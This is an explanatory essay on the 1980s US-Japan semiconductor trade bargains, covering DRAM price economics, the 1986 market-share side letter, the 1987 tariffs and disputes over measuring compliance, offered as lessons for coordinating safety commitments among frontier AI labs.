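# Government bargains with the chip industry as models for AI safety coordination

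## The chip industry in the 1980s and why it is compared with AI

Semiconductors, or chips, are small silicon circuits that store and process data in computers, telephones, cars and weapons. At the end of the 1970s American firms sold more than 60 percent of the world's chips. By the middle of 1985 Japanese firms had matched the American share and dominated the market for memory chips, and American firms were asking Washington for help. Over the next few years the United States government made a series of bargains with Japan and with its own chip makers. A bargain here means that a government gives firms, or another government, something of commercial value in return for conduct it wants. In the best-known bargain, made in 1986, Japan agreed to stop selling chips abroad below cost and to help foreign firms win a fifth of its home market. Later in the decade the Pentagon and fourteen American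 companies jointly funded SEMATECH, a consortium that did research the competing companies all needed.

Some writers on AI policy now offer these bargains as models, because governments again want a small group of rival firms to do things that would be hard for any one of them to do alone. The chip makers' demands, and the terms they would accept, depended heavily on the economics of memory chips.

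### Why memory prices collapse

The trade dispute with Japan centred on the DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the standard chip in which a computer keeps the data it is working with. A DRAM stores each bit, a one or a zero, as an electric charge on a tiny capacitor. It is called dynamic because the charge leaks and circuits on the chip must keep refreshing it. More important for the dispute, one firm's DRAM works as well as another's. In 1986 the US International Trade Commission (USITC), which judges whether imports have injured an American industry, found Japanese and American DRAMs essentially interchangeable, down to the spacing of the pins. Buyers therefore have little reason to pay one maker more than another.

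DRAMs come in generations, each holding four times as much data as the one before. Irwin (1996), in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, dates the 1K chip (about a thousand bits) to 1970, the 4K to 1973, the 16K to 1976, the 64K to 1979, the 256K to 1982 and the one-megabit chip to 1985. Customers switch once a new chip costs no more per bit than the old one, and a firm's investment in the old generation then loses most of its value. The 16K chip reached that point in 1978, and a firm without one ready could lose its sales within months.

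A DRAM maker has only a few years to earn back what it spent on design and plant. That spending is nearly all of its cost, since the materials and labour in one more chip cost very little. Suppose a firm has spent $100 million and can then make each chip for 50 cents. At a price of $3, it recovers its money after 40 million chips. At $1, it would need to sell 200 million, which it probably never will, but it still earns 50 cents above production cost on each chip, so it keeps producing. Its rivals do the same, and the price falls towards 50 cents. Makers also become more efficient as they produce more (economists call this learning by doing), so a firm that cuts output in a slump risks coming out of it with higher costs than its competitors.

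The word the American firms used most was "dumping", which in American trade law means exporting goods at less than their home price or their full cost of production, including design and the plant. By that test, almost anyone who exports DRAMs in a deep slump is likely to be dumping. The American firms also called the low prices "predatory" and "unfair". Irwin, an economist who served on the staff of the president's Council of Economic Advisers during part of the dispute, replies that high output and full warehouses produce such prices when demand drops, regardless of intent.

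### The slump of 1985

Between 1981 and 1984 American shipments of microcomputers grew fivefold. Chip makers expected more of the same, and in 1984 American firms raised their capital spending by about half. Then in 1985 microcomputer shipments fell by 8 percent. Chip sales as a whole fell by about 20 percent and the DRAM market by about 60 percent. Irwin gives these figures for prices and for the American merchant firms, the companies that make chips to sell to others:

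| | 1984 | 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a 64K DRAM | about $3.00 (first quarter) | $0.75 (mid-year) |
| Price of a 256K DRAM | $31 (first quarter) | $3 (mid-year) |
| Pretax income as a share of sales | over 14% | almost −10% |
| Share of factory capacity in use | over 70% | under 45% |

The number of chips sold fell far less than the price. The USITC counted about 422 million DRAMs going to American users in 1984 and 362 million in 1985, a drop of 14 percent. The number was still higher in 1985 than in 1983.

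Most American merchant firms gave up on DRAMs. National Semiconductor stopped production in April 1985 and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) in May. Intel, which had begun cutting back the previous autumn, announced in October that it was leaving the business. That same month, United Technologies closed its subsidiary Mostek, and it then sold the assets to a French company. Irwin says Mostek went bankrupt, but the USITC's account dates from the time and is more specific. Motorola also left. There had been 15 American producers of the 4K chip and, at one time, 10 of the 64K. After 1985, Texas Instruments and the much smaller Micron were the only American firms still selling DRAMs on the open market, though IBM and AT&T kept making them for their own machines. Most of the firms that left survived by making other products. Intel and others turned to microprocessors and similar designs, according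 to American Affairs' *How Intel's Innovation Problem Became a National Security Crisis*.

Japanese competition hurt American chip firms less in 1985 than the firms' complaints suggested. Irwin, citing a 1987 study by a group of federal agency staff, attributes three quarters of that year's fall in American chip revenue to shrinking demand and one quarter to lost market share. Japan's share of the American chip market fell in the two years after 1984, and Japanese firms suffered similar losses and layoffs.

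That split between demand and market share should not be given too much weight, though, because it covers a single year and all kinds of chip. In DRAMs, the American share of the world market fell from 70 percent in 1978 to 20 percent in 1986, while the Japanese share rose from under 30 percent to 75 percent. The split also leaves out that Japanese firms had built much of the spare capacity that made prices drop so far once demand weakened.

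Japanese firms had gained their position largely by investing through slumps. American firms cut their spending after the recession of 1974–75 and ran short of capacity when demand surged in 1977, so Japanese newcomers filled the orders and held 40 percent of the 16K market by 1979. The Japanese firms kept investing through the next recession, and by the end of 1981 they had 70 percent of the 64K market. From 1978 to 1985 they put about 28 percent of their sales into plant and equipment, against 16 percent for American firms. They could afford to because many had close ties to a large bank that would support them through a bad year, and because they were big electronics companies with other products to sell. Quality also helped. In 1981 a Hewlett-Packard representative reported many fewer defects in Japanese 16K chips than in American ones. American producers heatedly denied this but later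 admitted it.

Some Americans concluded that their industry was badly structured. In 1989 an MIT commission said that the merchant firms were "too fragmented" and should consolidate. Langlois and Steinmueller (1999) dispute that diagnosis, and the later success of the firms that moved into other chips supports their view.

### The parties and what they wanted

American chip makers had different interests. Merchant firms, including Intel, AMD, National Semiconductor and Micron, made their money selling chips, so they benefited from high prices and weaker Japanese competition. Captive producers such as IBM, AT&T and Hewlett-Packard made chips mainly for their own products. IBM was the world's largest chip maker but still had to buy great quantities from others, so it wanted low prices. It also had large investments in Japan to protect. Texas Instruments fell between these groups. It sold chips,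 but it made some of them in Japan and did not want trade barriers between those factories and its American customers.

These firms had to agree with one another before they could ask the government for anything as an industry. Five merchant companies founded the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) in 1977, and in 1982 they brought in IBM and other captive producers because the small group lacked weight in Washington. The larger membership made the SIA more moderate. Individual merchant firms accused Japan of dumping from the late 1970s on, but the SIA never filed a dumping complaint because the captive producers would not accept one. All the members could agree on seeking access to the Japanese market, since more sales there did not threaten to raise anyone's costs in the United States. This did much to shape the industry's later demands.

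Besides the captive producers, there were the ordinary buyers of chips, the most important of which were the computer makers. Chips made up 6.4 percent of the value of American computer output in 1982 and 15 percent in 1986. The computer industry was somewhat larger than the chip industry and had the most to lose from higher memory prices. But its trade association included many SIA members and supported the complaint about access to the Japanese market, and for some years no organised group represented the buyers against the chip makers.

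The United States government was also divided. Some senior officials at the Commerce Department, which ran dumping investigations, championed the industry. The State Department and the National Security Council cared more about keeping Japan as an ally. The Justice Department enforced antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade, and it was wary of anything that resembled price-fixing, even the collection of price data. The Pentagon stayed neutral although its weapons relied increasingly on commercial electronics, partly because a faction there was content to buy cheap components from a friendly country. The Central Intelligence Agency worried about dependence on foreign chips. At cabinet meetings, the US Trade Representative, Clayton Yeutter, sometimes argued the national security case while the National Security Advisor opposed him.

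In Japan, ten large electronics companies, including NEC, Hitachi, Toshiba and Fujitsu, made about 80 percent of the country's chips and used about half of those sold there. They bought from one another under long-standing relationships that American newcomers found hard to break into, even after Japan removed most of its formal import barriers in 1975. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) oversaw these firms. It had few legal powers to direct them and relied on administrative guidance, which meant informal instructions that firms were expected to follow but not legally required to.

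MITI had also paid for a joint research programme in the late 1970s. Irwin estimates that the government spent $200 million over four years, while CSIS's *Japan's Semiconductor Industrial Policy from the 1970s to Today* gives $300 million. The SIA claimed that total Japanese support in 1976–82 was between $507 million and $2 billion, but Irwin considers the formal support modest. The SIA had a reason to stress the government's role, because it hoped to act under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which had until then been used only against the policies of foreign governments. American negotiators therefore sought promises from MITI, although private companies set the prices and chose whose chips to buy.

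### The AI problem

The frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, are also caught in a race. Governments want them to test their models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, limit harm from them, and protect them from theft. This takes time and money. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and its expanded monitoring was to use roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models it watches, according to SmarterX. A lab that accepts such delays and expense alone may fall behind one that does not. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes the danger as a "race to the bottom" in which commercial pressure weakens safety, and adds that labs may avoid cooperating on safety for fear of antitrust action. Amodei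 (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can make the risks more acute and that the pace must slow. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asks on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national requirements and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. The labs have made some arrangements with the US government, but those leave much of this unsettled.

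People looking for a way out of this problem are drawn to the chip bargains, though they want different things from them. In The Fulcrum's *A Proven Playbook for AI Leadership*, Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, calls for a "SEMATECH for AI" that would pay for basic research and better tests of what models can do. He mainly wants to keep the United States ahead and opposes any new regulatory structure, so his proposal answers only part of the problem. Kreps (2026), in *The Integrated Circuit and the Future of AI Leadership*, also finds the comparison with the chip industry useful but warns that it is not exact. The Air Force paid for early chip production when no commercial buyer would, whereas private firms built today's leading AI systems and the government is a customer with less influence over what they do.

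There is another difference. When chip makers competed too hard, they ruined one another and their customers got cheap memory. If AI labs compete too hard, the harm could fall on people who never bought anything from them. A government that restrains competition may therefore be protecting producers in one case and the public in the other, and it helps to put the same questions to each chip bargain:

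- What did each side give? Governments had tariffs, money and relief from antitrust law to offer or withhold. Firms and foreign ministries could offer prices, purchases, data or engineers.
- What did they write down, and was the text public? Negotiators put some promises in published agreements and others in confidential letters, and vague wording let each side believe it had won.
- Who measured compliance, and with whose figures? Only a chip maker knew its own costs. In a 1983 report that accused Japan of unfair practices, the SIA in effect conceded that it could not prove dumping, because it did not know what Japanese chips cost to make.
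- What did a breach cost, and could the injured side impose that cost without hurting itself or an ally?
- Who outside the deal paid for it? The computer makers are the obvious candidates, along with anyone who bought a computer.

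## The 1982 and 1983 talks: agreements without targets or penalties

The United States first tried to settle its chip dispute with Japan through the US-Japan High Technology Working Group, which negotiated two agreements in 1982 and 1983. Both countries cut their tariffs as a result, and the Commerce Department began to receive figures on Japanese chip shipments. But American firms sold hardly any more chips in Japan afterwards, and neither agreement set a target that Washington could cite or a penalty it could impose.

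Chip makers had been asking for help since the late 1970s. When executives told Robert Strauss, President Carter's trade representative, that the Japanese were coming, Strauss reportedly answered, "So?" The SIA then prompted a Senate subcommittee to ask the USITC to study the industry. The commission concluded in late 1979 that American firms could keep their lead despite foreign trade barriers and subsidies.

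Chip prices fell steeply in 1981, and that autumn Robert Noyce of Intel, Charles Sporck of National Semiconductor and Jerry Sanders of AMD began making regular trips to Washington. They wanted Japanese firms to stop dumping and to stop copying new chip designs, and they wanted to sell in Japan as freely as Japanese firms sold in the United States. According to Irwin, most officials were sceptical. The new Reagan administration professed free trade, and many of its members thought competition would do the chip makers good. The industry did not look desperate either. Merchant firms' sales fell 7.1 percent in 1981, but they had grown almost 30 percent in each of the previous three years, and the firms were still making money. In 1982 William Brock, Reagan's trade representative, advised the SIA against filing a Section 301 complaint because the case looked weak while American firms held about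 twice Japan's share of the world market.

Congress was harder to put off. The country was in a deep recession, Silicon Valley had admirers in both parties, and members wanted the administration at least to appear to act. Brock formed the Working Group in response. Its American members had no precise goal, and the government did not treat the talks as a priority.

### Commerce's warning and the antitrust inquiry

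Early in 1982 Motorola considered filing a dumping complaint over Japanese 64K DRAMs. It decided against this to protect its partnership with Hitachi and because IBM, which had just joined the SIA, strongly opposed the idea. Instead Motorola asked the Commerce Department to monitor Japanese prices informally. Officials felt they could do little without a formal complaint. Clyde Prestowitz, then a deputy assistant secretary at Commerce and one of the industry's few allies there, later wrote that "our only tools were bluff and persuasion".

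Lionel Olmer, the under secretary responsible for the dumping laws, used the bluff by telling MITI that Commerce was inclined to monitor the prices of Japanese chips in the United States. MITI passed this on to the Japanese firms, which reduced their exports to America. According to the economist Kenneth Flamm, whom Irwin cites, the Japanese industry openly acknowledged cutting exports on MITI's guidance. A few months later the Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation into reports that Japanese firms were colluding to raise prices in the American market.

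The Justice Department's concern was reasonable. When several competing exporters all ship less at about the same time, buyers pay more, which is also the aim of a price-fixing ring. Computer makers paid the same for memory whether or not a ministry had prompted the firms. But the Japanese firms had done roughly what one department wanted, and another was now investigating them for it. The inquiry came to nothing, though it must have made them wonder whether cooperating with Washington was safe.

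The warning should not get too much credit, however. Irwin does not say how far exports to the United States fell, and Japan's exports of integrated circuits to all countries rose 43 percent, from 199.6 billion yen in 1981 to 285.1 billion in 1982, according to trade figures in Hart's *The Origins of the U.S.-Japanese Semiconductor Dispute* (1987). The cut probably covered only some chips, or did not last long.

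### What the American negotiators ruled out

The American team for the Working Group came from the Trade Representative's office, the Council of Economic Advisers, the National Security Council, the budget office, and the departments of State, Labor, Treasury, Commerce and Defense. Its members had to agree on a position before they met the Japanese. Prestowitz, one of the negotiators, describes how they did so in a passage that Irwin quotes.

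The American negotiators could ask for better access to the Japanese market, but not for a particular market share or sales volume, because that would violate free-trade doctrine. They could collect figures on how many chips Japanese firms shipped, but not on prices, because the Justice Department worried about price-fixing. They could not suggest, even as a bargaining tactic, that the United States would retaliate if Japan refused, because the State Department and the National Security Council feared for the wider relationship with Japan. So they asked for a more open market, which they did not define, and for a system of counting shipments.

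Because the agreements set no sales target, Japan could present almost any gesture as progress. Shipment statistics could show a surge of exports but not dumping, which depends on price. Retaliation was excluded, so Japan faced no penalty for doing little.

Prestowitz wanted a tougher line, which may have colored his account. Some of the American caution was reasonable. In 1982 Japanese firms had 7.5 percent of the American chip market, while American firms had about 10 percent of the Japanese one, so a demand for a guaranteed share would have been awkward to defend. Japan had also removed most of its formal barriers seven years earlier. To guarantee a market share, its government would have had to tell private companies whose chips to buy, which conflicted with what American officials usually meant by free trade.

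The timing of the talks also mattered. Richardson, Olmer and Stern (1994), in *Trade Policy*, describe three camps in the Reagan administration (Olmer is the official who had warned MITI). The Council of Economic Advisers was the most consistent supporter of free trade. Commerce leaned towards managed trade, in which governments negotiate how much their countries will buy and sell. The Trade Representative's office and the White House staff were pragmatists who responded to political pressure. The free traders were strongest at the very start of the decade and lost influence after a fruitless meeting of GATT ministers in November 1982, by which time the Working Group had finished its first round.

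### The two texts and the chairman's note

Talks began in June 1982 and ended that November in an accord that Prestowitz called a "monument to clever drafting". The two governments stated some broad principles, agreed to reduce their tariffs on chips, and agreed to collect data on Japanese shipments so that the Commerce Department could follow the market better. Both tariffs became 4.2 percent, compared with 6 percent for the American tariff and 12 percent for the Japanese one in 1978.

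The 1982 agreement satisfied the industry's supporters for less than three months. Members of Congress threatened legislation, and chip firms might still have filed their own unfair-trade suits, so the American delegation went back for a second round that dealt only with access to the Japanese market.

The talks produced a set of recommendations in November 1983, which Irwin says "cannot really be called an agreement". Both countries were to abolish their chip tariffs, collect better data and remove barriers to investment. Japan's government "should encourage" chip users to give American suppliers more opportunities to sell, in the hope of lasting business ties.

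Prestowitz thought a confidential note from Kodama, the MITI negotiator, mattered more. Writing as chairman to the American negotiators, Prestowitz and Murphy, Kodama stated that MITI would "encourage" the major Japanese chip users to buy more American chips and form long-term relationships with American suppliers. Prestowitz read "encourage" as a euphemism for administrative guidance. So the note went further than the recommendations, which described what Japan's government ought to do, while Kodama committed MITI to approach particular buyers. But as Prestowitz reports it, the note contained no quantity or date.

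The SIA had asked for much more. In its 1983 report on Japanese industrial policy, it called for access that was "real, not 'cosmetic'", and for Japan's government to run an "affirmative action program" to achieve it.

### Why Japanese firms did not buy more

American firms had 9 percent of the Japanese chip market in 1973 and 11.4 percent in 1984, the year after Kodama's note, according to figures in Long's *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Dispute* (1988). Whatever MITI told the buyers had little effect.

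MITI persuaded firms to cut exports in 1982 but then failed to get them to buy more American chips. Cutting exports was easier because an exporter can ship fewer chips next month, and a firm that fears dumping duties has its own reason to do so. Buying American chips meant replacing a supplier, often the firm's own factory or a regular trading partner. Fujitsu's captive production was about 50 percent in the mid-1980s and Sanyo's about 75 percent. The big firms also specialised in different chips, so they needed one another's. MITI's encouragement did not change these arrangements, which Irwin considers the main reason it failed.

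Product mix may also account for some of the gap. Consumer electronics made up 47 percent of Japanese chip demand in 1984 but only 8 percent of American demand, the largest share of which came from computers and other data processing. Hart explains that Japanese firms had become good at low-power chips for watches, calculators and similar goods, while American firms did best in microprocessors and computer memory. But product mix probably doesn't explain all of the gap, because American firms had 55 percent of the European market, where consumer electronics was also one of the industry's biggest customers.

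### The recovery of 1983

The talks stopped because demand for chips began to surge in the middle of 1983, and American chip executives, who now had orders to fill and factories to build, stopped pressing the government. Chip sales in the United States grew by 4.1 percent in 1982, 8.5 percent in 1983 and 37.5 percent in 1984, according to Electronic Industries Association figures that Hart cites. Merchant firms still made a small loss over 1983 as a whole.

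So the recommendations of November 1983 came out when the people who had demanded them were losing interest. This mattered more than it would have with a formal agreement. The American negotiators could not threaten retaliation themselves, and the second round had come about because Congress or the chip firms might do something worse. That threat receded during the boom, and MITI had less reason to press Japanese companies to change their suppliers. The industry began pressing Washington again in the next slump, in 1985.

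### Tariffs, statistics and a grievance

The Working Group did make progress on tariffs. Congress authorised the president to negotiate lower chip tariffs in the Trade and Tariff Act of 1984, and in February 1985 Brock and Japan's foreign minister exchanged letters that eliminated most of them.

The SIA wanted this badly, even though the industry was complaining about imports, because American firms did much of their assembly in Southeast Asia and shipped the chips back. The SIA estimated that American companies accounted for 75 percent of chip imports into the United States and would save roughly $100 million a year. The USITC likewise found that imports of the high-technology products it studied between 1979 and 1983 were largely transactions between American firms and their own foreign subsidiaries. Trade associations representing computer makers also supported the change.

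Micron, which made little except memory chips, objected that Japanese firms would sell more in the United States while American firms would sell no more in Japan. It also wanted to wait until the European Community and South Korea lowered their tariffs, then 17 and 30 percent, because the United States would have to drop its duty for them too. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, a union, also objected. It expected companies to move more work abroad and calculated that Japanese firms would gain five times as much as American ones, because Japan exported so much more.

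Both objections had some merit, but the sums were small. A saving of $100 million equaled about 0.5 percent of the American industry's 1984 shipments. A 4.2 percent duty would have done little to protect Micron from the 1985 price collapse.

The tariff promise was also much easier to keep than the purchasing promise. Each government could abolish its duty alone, merchant and captive producers both wanted that, and any importer could tell whether customs officers were still collecting it. No Japanese company had to change its suppliers. The statistics were a smaller gain because they gave Commerce data on volumes but not prices.

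In 1984 Congress granted another of the chip makers' 1981 requests by banning the copying of chip designs. It also relaxed antitrust law for joint research that year, but neither law came out of the talks with Japan.

The industry also gained a grievance. When the SIA filed its Section 301 petition in June 1985, it cited the 1983 commitments among the obligations that Japan had failed to meet. Prestowitz's weak document was therefore of some use, though the SIA probably did not need it to bring a case, because Congress had widened Section 301 in the 1984 trade act to cover practices that denied American firms "fair and equitable market opportunities". The complaint about Japan fit that description fairly well even without a broken promise. The 1983 text was more useful as evidence that polite requests had already failed. Long, who interviewed people involved in trade policy, reports that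 by 1988 many American officials discounted the Japanese government's commitments after a long series of promises to open its markets.

It is hard to say whether Japan broke this promise. The SIA pointed out that the expected sales had not appeared, but Kodama had offered only encouragement. MITI could have telephoned every large chip buyer in Japan, as the note provided, and the American share could still have been 11 percent.

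## The 1986 promise of a 20 percent market share

In a confidential letter that accompanied the 1986 chip agreement with the United States, Japan's government accepted that foreign companies could win slightly more than 20 percent of the Japanese market within five years, up from 8.5 percent at the time. In 1982, U.S. agencies had forbidden their negotiators to ask for that number. Less than seven months after the 1986 signing, President Reagan announced 100 percent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods, partly because the foreign share had hardly moved. It reached 20.2 percent at the end of 1992, more than a year late.

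### The petition of June 1985

The SIA had lobbied Congress to widen Section 301 in 1984. Until then the statute had not defined the "unreasonable" practices it covered. The new wording let the SIA challenge buying habits and administrative guidance as well as quotas and tariffs.

The politics had also changed since 1982, when William Brock discouraged a petition. The dollar had risen sharply, the trade deficit was large, and the administration feared that Congress would force it to punish countries that ran surpluses with the United States. By opening a foreign market, the administration could look tough without closing the American one. It helped that Brock's successor, Clayton Yeutter, and Yeutter's deputy, Michael Smith, had worked in the Ford administration with Alan Wolff, the SIA's main lawyer.

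The SIA first had to settle the matter among its own members. It expected the case to cost $900,000 and raised the money through a special charge on top of the usual dues. Intel and AMD supported a draft that called for limits on Japanese chip imports if talks on market access failed. IBM and other large chip buyers objected, and the SIA removed the demand so that they would not oppose the whole petition. The version it filed on 14 June 1985 still recommended sanctions as a last resort, provided that American buyers could get enough chips.

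The main evidence from the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) was a comparison of market shares. In 1984 American firms made 83 percent of chip sales in the United States, 55 percent in Europe, 47 percent in the remaining, mostly Asian, markets and 11 percent in Japan. Their share in Japan had barely changed in a decade. The SIA blamed "buy Japan" attitudes, reciprocal dealing among the big Japanese electronics companies, and a Japanese government that condoned both.

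Economists in the administration found this unconvincing, and Irwin largely agrees. The same figures fit a simpler explanation, that American producers dominated America, Japanese producers dominated Japan, and the two split the rest, with an American advantage in Europe because American firms had built factories there behind the tariff wall. The SIA could name past Japanese policies that had kept imports out but no current one. American chip makers were also in a poor position to complain about closed distribution channels, since they dropped distributors that carried Japanese chips, and Japanese producers had only one nationwide distributor in the United States.

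The SIA's suspicions had some basis, though. According to Kaufman's *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement*, when MITI let Texas Instruments into Japan in 1964, it warned the company that its share of the market would never exceed 10 percent. As late as the 1980s, MITI also reportedly had standing instructions for buyers to choose a Japanese model over an equivalent foreign one. The Texas Instruments story comes from an SIA member's testimony to Congress and the instructions from a popular book about the chip war, so neither is conclusive. But such instructions would have been the kind of government practice that the petition lacked.

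### A deadline at last

A formal petition set deadlines, which the earlier talks had lacked. Trade Representative Yeutter had 45 days to accept or reject it, and he opened the case in less than a month. The law then gave the two governments until 1 July 1986 to reach a settlement, with US retaliation as the alternative. That deadline was later extended to 31 July. Having accepted the case, the administration would also look weak if it got nothing.

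The Commerce Department was due to rule at about the same time on several complaints that Japanese firms were dumping memory chips. Without an agreement, duties would follow automatically. In May 1986 the House of Representatives voted 408 to 5 to recommend retaliation if the market-access talks failed. In late June Smith told the Japanese that the cabinet was ready to retaliate, which was apparently a bluff. Prestowitz, who had negotiated the earlier texts, later wrote that no one would ever know how the cabinet would have voted.

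Early in 1986, MITI had reportedly offered a narrower guarantee, that Japan's five largest chip users would buy 20 percent of their chips from American suppliers by 1990. The SIA rejected the offer because it would raise the American share of the whole market by only four points, to about 13 percent. Studies the SIA had commissioned estimated that American firms would hold 24 to 40 percent of an open market.

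In Tokyo on 28 May 1986, Yeutter asked MITI's minister, Michio Watanabe, for a 20 percent market share. Irwin corrects Prestowitz's claim that American negotiators still could not ask for a figure that year and ended up "winking and nodding across the table". Lower officials had no authority to name a figure, but Yeutter did. During the Washington sessions, SIA representatives often waited in an adjacent room to tell the American team what they would accept. The two sides reached agreement shortly before midnight on 30 July.

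### What Japan put in writing

The public agreement, signed on 2 September 1986, contained no market-share figure. Japan promised to "impress upon" its chip producers and users the need to take up opportunities for foreign firms, and both governments agreed that improvement should be "gradual and steady". This language was hardly stronger than that of 1983. Bartl (1992), in *The 1991 U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement*, also lists some practical help: an organisation to help American companies make sales and check the quality of their chips, a research fellowship programme, seminars, and access to research sponsored by the Japanese government. Separate clauses committed Japan to stop dumping.

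In the side letter, Japan's government "recognizes the U.S. semiconductor industry's expectation" that foreign-owned companies would reach "at least slightly above 20 percent" of the Japanese market in five years. It "considers that this can be realized and welcomes its realization". The next sentence made the result depend on competition, the sales efforts of the foreign companies, the purchasing efforts of Japanese users and the efforts of both governments.

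Taken literally, the letter described the 20 percent share as the American industry's expectation, which Japan only forecast and welcomed. MITI promised only to encourage purchases. The letter had no formula for measuring the share, no interim targets and no penalty. American officials still treated the 20 percent figure as a commitment, while Japan maintained that it had agreed only to support an American goal. Kaufman notes that people on the American side usually called it a "target" or "goal" when speaking to the American press, and a "benchmark" or "measure of success" when arguing with opponents of government-run trade.

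The Financial Times had printed part of the letter before the negotiators finished, but the letter stayed officially secret, and the trade representative's office withheld it even from other American agencies. Secrecy let both governments deny that they had divided up a market, but it hurt the Americans more because they could not publish the text they accused Japan of violating.

Because GATT rules generally required Japan to treat its trading partners equally, the drafters also avoided naming a favoured country and referred in the letter to "foreign capital-affiliated companies". This wording classified firms by ownership, so a chip that Texas Instruments made in Japan counted as foreign. In 1988 a GATT panel, ruling on a European complaint, found insufficient evidence that Japan was favouring American firms. Kaufman attributes this finding partly to both governments' denial that a target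 existed.

### The tariffs of 1987

The SIA tracked the foreign share every quarter. It was 8.5 percent in the second quarter of 1986, just before the agreement, and 8.6 percent in the second half of the year. The SIA took this as proof that Japan was not complying. At the end of January 1987 the administration gave Japan 60 days to show that it was enforcing the agreement. On 19 March the Senate voted 93 to 0 for a resolution urging the administration to force compliance, and on 27 March the White House announced that it intended to retaliate. The tariffs took effect on 17 April.

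Japan was behind schedule, if "gradual and steady" implied a schedule. A steady rise from 8.5 to 20 percent over five years meant gaining almost 0.6 of a point each quarter, which would have put the share at about 9.7 percent at the end of 1986 and 10.2 percent in the first quarter of 1987. The actual figure for that quarter was 9.0 percent, about one point short, less than a year into a five-year forecast. Officials learned this figure only after they had begun preparing the tariffs. A chip maker can lose a customer in a month but usually needs much longer to win one, because the customer has to test the new chips and sometimes redesign a product around them, and MITI had no power to make companies do that in a single winter.

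The administration's haste had a lot to do with Congress. Agencies that had disliked the agreement now wanted to enforce it, because another failed deal with Japan would have damaged their standing on Capitol Hill. Dumping outside the United States gave them a second grievance, and a stronger one, since it was going on at the time. The administration calculated the two parts of the penalty separately:

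| Part of the sanctions | Amount | When the United States lifted it |
|---|---|---|
| Dumping in other countries | $135 million | $51 million in June 1987, $84 million in November 1987 |
| Lack of progress on market share | $165 million | With the new agreement of June 1991 |

The tariffs applied to laptop and desktop computers, televisions and power tools. Officials chose goods that were made by the main Japanese chip producers, including NEC, Toshiba, Hitachi and Matsushita, and that Americans could buy from other suppliers, though laptops were an exception. Taxing the chips themselves would have directly hurt the computer makers that bought them.

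Bartl describes how the tariff on computers with more advanced processors still hurt American companies such as IBM and Zenith, which imported such machines. The Customs Service then ruled that a circuit board able to process data on its own was a computer, so the 100 percent tariff also applied to imported boards. The SIA joined the computer makers in protesting, although the tariffs existed largely for its benefit. The ruling stood, and some firms avoided the tariff by importing boards with enough chips missing to pass as parts, then adding the chips in America.

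The Japanese government was stunned, but Irwin cites reports that some MITI officials were privately pleased. MITI had struggled to make the chip companies follow its guidance, and now it could show them what happened when they ignored it.

### How to count a foreign chip

The market share is foreign companies' chip sales in Japan divided by all chip sales there. The 1986 agreement contained no formula for calculating it, so each government used one that suited its case. According to Bartl, near the end of the agreement the American method gave a foreign share of about 13 percent and the Japanese method gave about 16 percent.

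Much of the gap arose because MITI counted chips that American companies made in Japan for their own use and chips that Japanese companies made for sale under an American brand, while the Americans counted neither. In a market of $20 billion, roughly the size of Japan's, the American count of 13 percent came to $2.6 billion and the Japanese count of 16 percent came to $3.2 billion, a difference of about $600 million. Reaching the target of 20 percent, or $4 billion, would have taken another $1.4 billion of foreign sales on the American count and $800 million on the Japanese count.

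An older argument concerned which chips to count in the total market. Critics whom Kaufman cites complained that the SIA counted the chips Japanese companies made for themselves in the Japanese market, but left out IBM's in-house chips when it measured the American market. Irwin estimates that about a quarter of the chips used in Japan were made in-house. If foreign firms sold 11 of every 100 chips, excluding those 25 would raise their share from 11 percent to almost 15 percent. Irwin reports that by the SIA's own numbers the share without in-house chips was already close to 20 percent, though that would require more in-house production than his estimate of a quarter.

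Neither method is clearly right. American firms could not win orders that Toshiba filled from its own factory, so counting those chips made the target harder to reach. But much of the SIA's complaint was that companies supplied themselves and their partners, and leaving out in-house chips would have hidden some of that.

The 1991 agreement cleared up part of this. Foreign chip makers would report their Japanese sales directly to the American government, MITI would supply the size of the total market, and the two governments would verify the data together. MITI still published its own, higher figure.

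### From 9 percent to 20 percent

The market shares below use the American method of counting. The figures for 1989 to 1991 come from Bartl, and the SIA had recalculated them under the 1991 rules. The rest come from Irwin.

| Period | Foreign share of the Japanese market |
|---|---|
| Second quarter of 1986 | 8.5% |
| Second half of 1986 | 8.6% |
| First quarter of 1987 | 9.0% |
| During 1989 | rose from 11.7% to 13.5% |
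| During 1990 | 13.5%, then a peak of 15.5%, then 14.0% |
| Second quarter of 1991 | 14.7% |
| Fourth quarter of 1991 | 14.4% |
| Fourth quarter of 1992 | 20.2% |
| Middle of 1993 | nearly 18% |

Some of the rise between 1987 and 1989 may come from the new rules, which gave a foreign share for 1991 more than a point higher than the old rules did. The share rose by about two points in 1989 and then stalled.

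By the middle of 1989 the five big electronics companies, Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC, Mitsubishi and Toshiba, were buying 20 percent of their chips from foreign suppliers, although an Intel spokesman pointed out that this figure left out their many subcontractors. MITI had offered almost exactly that in early 1986, and the industry had turned it down. The SIA had predicted that this level of buying would give foreign suppliers about 13 percent of the market, and that was roughly their share at the original deadline.

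Support for the target was weakening in Washington by this time. Carla Hills, President Bush's trade representative, criticised the 20 percent figure as managed trade and said she wanted "process not results". American computer makers, angry about memory prices, opposed extending the agreement. Hills's office told the chip and computer makers to settle their differences, and in October 1990 they proposed dropping the price controls and keeping the 20 percent target, with a new deadline at the end of 1992.

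Japanese officials at first saw no need for a new agreement and called any fixed share inappropriate. Japan eventually let the number appear in the public text, and in return the United States lifted the remaining $165 million of sanctions. In the agreement of 4 June 1991, Japan again recognised the American industry's expectation, now of "more than 20 percent", and again considered that it could be realised. The two governments added that this was "neither a guarantee, a ceiling, nor a floor", so the number was no more binding than before.

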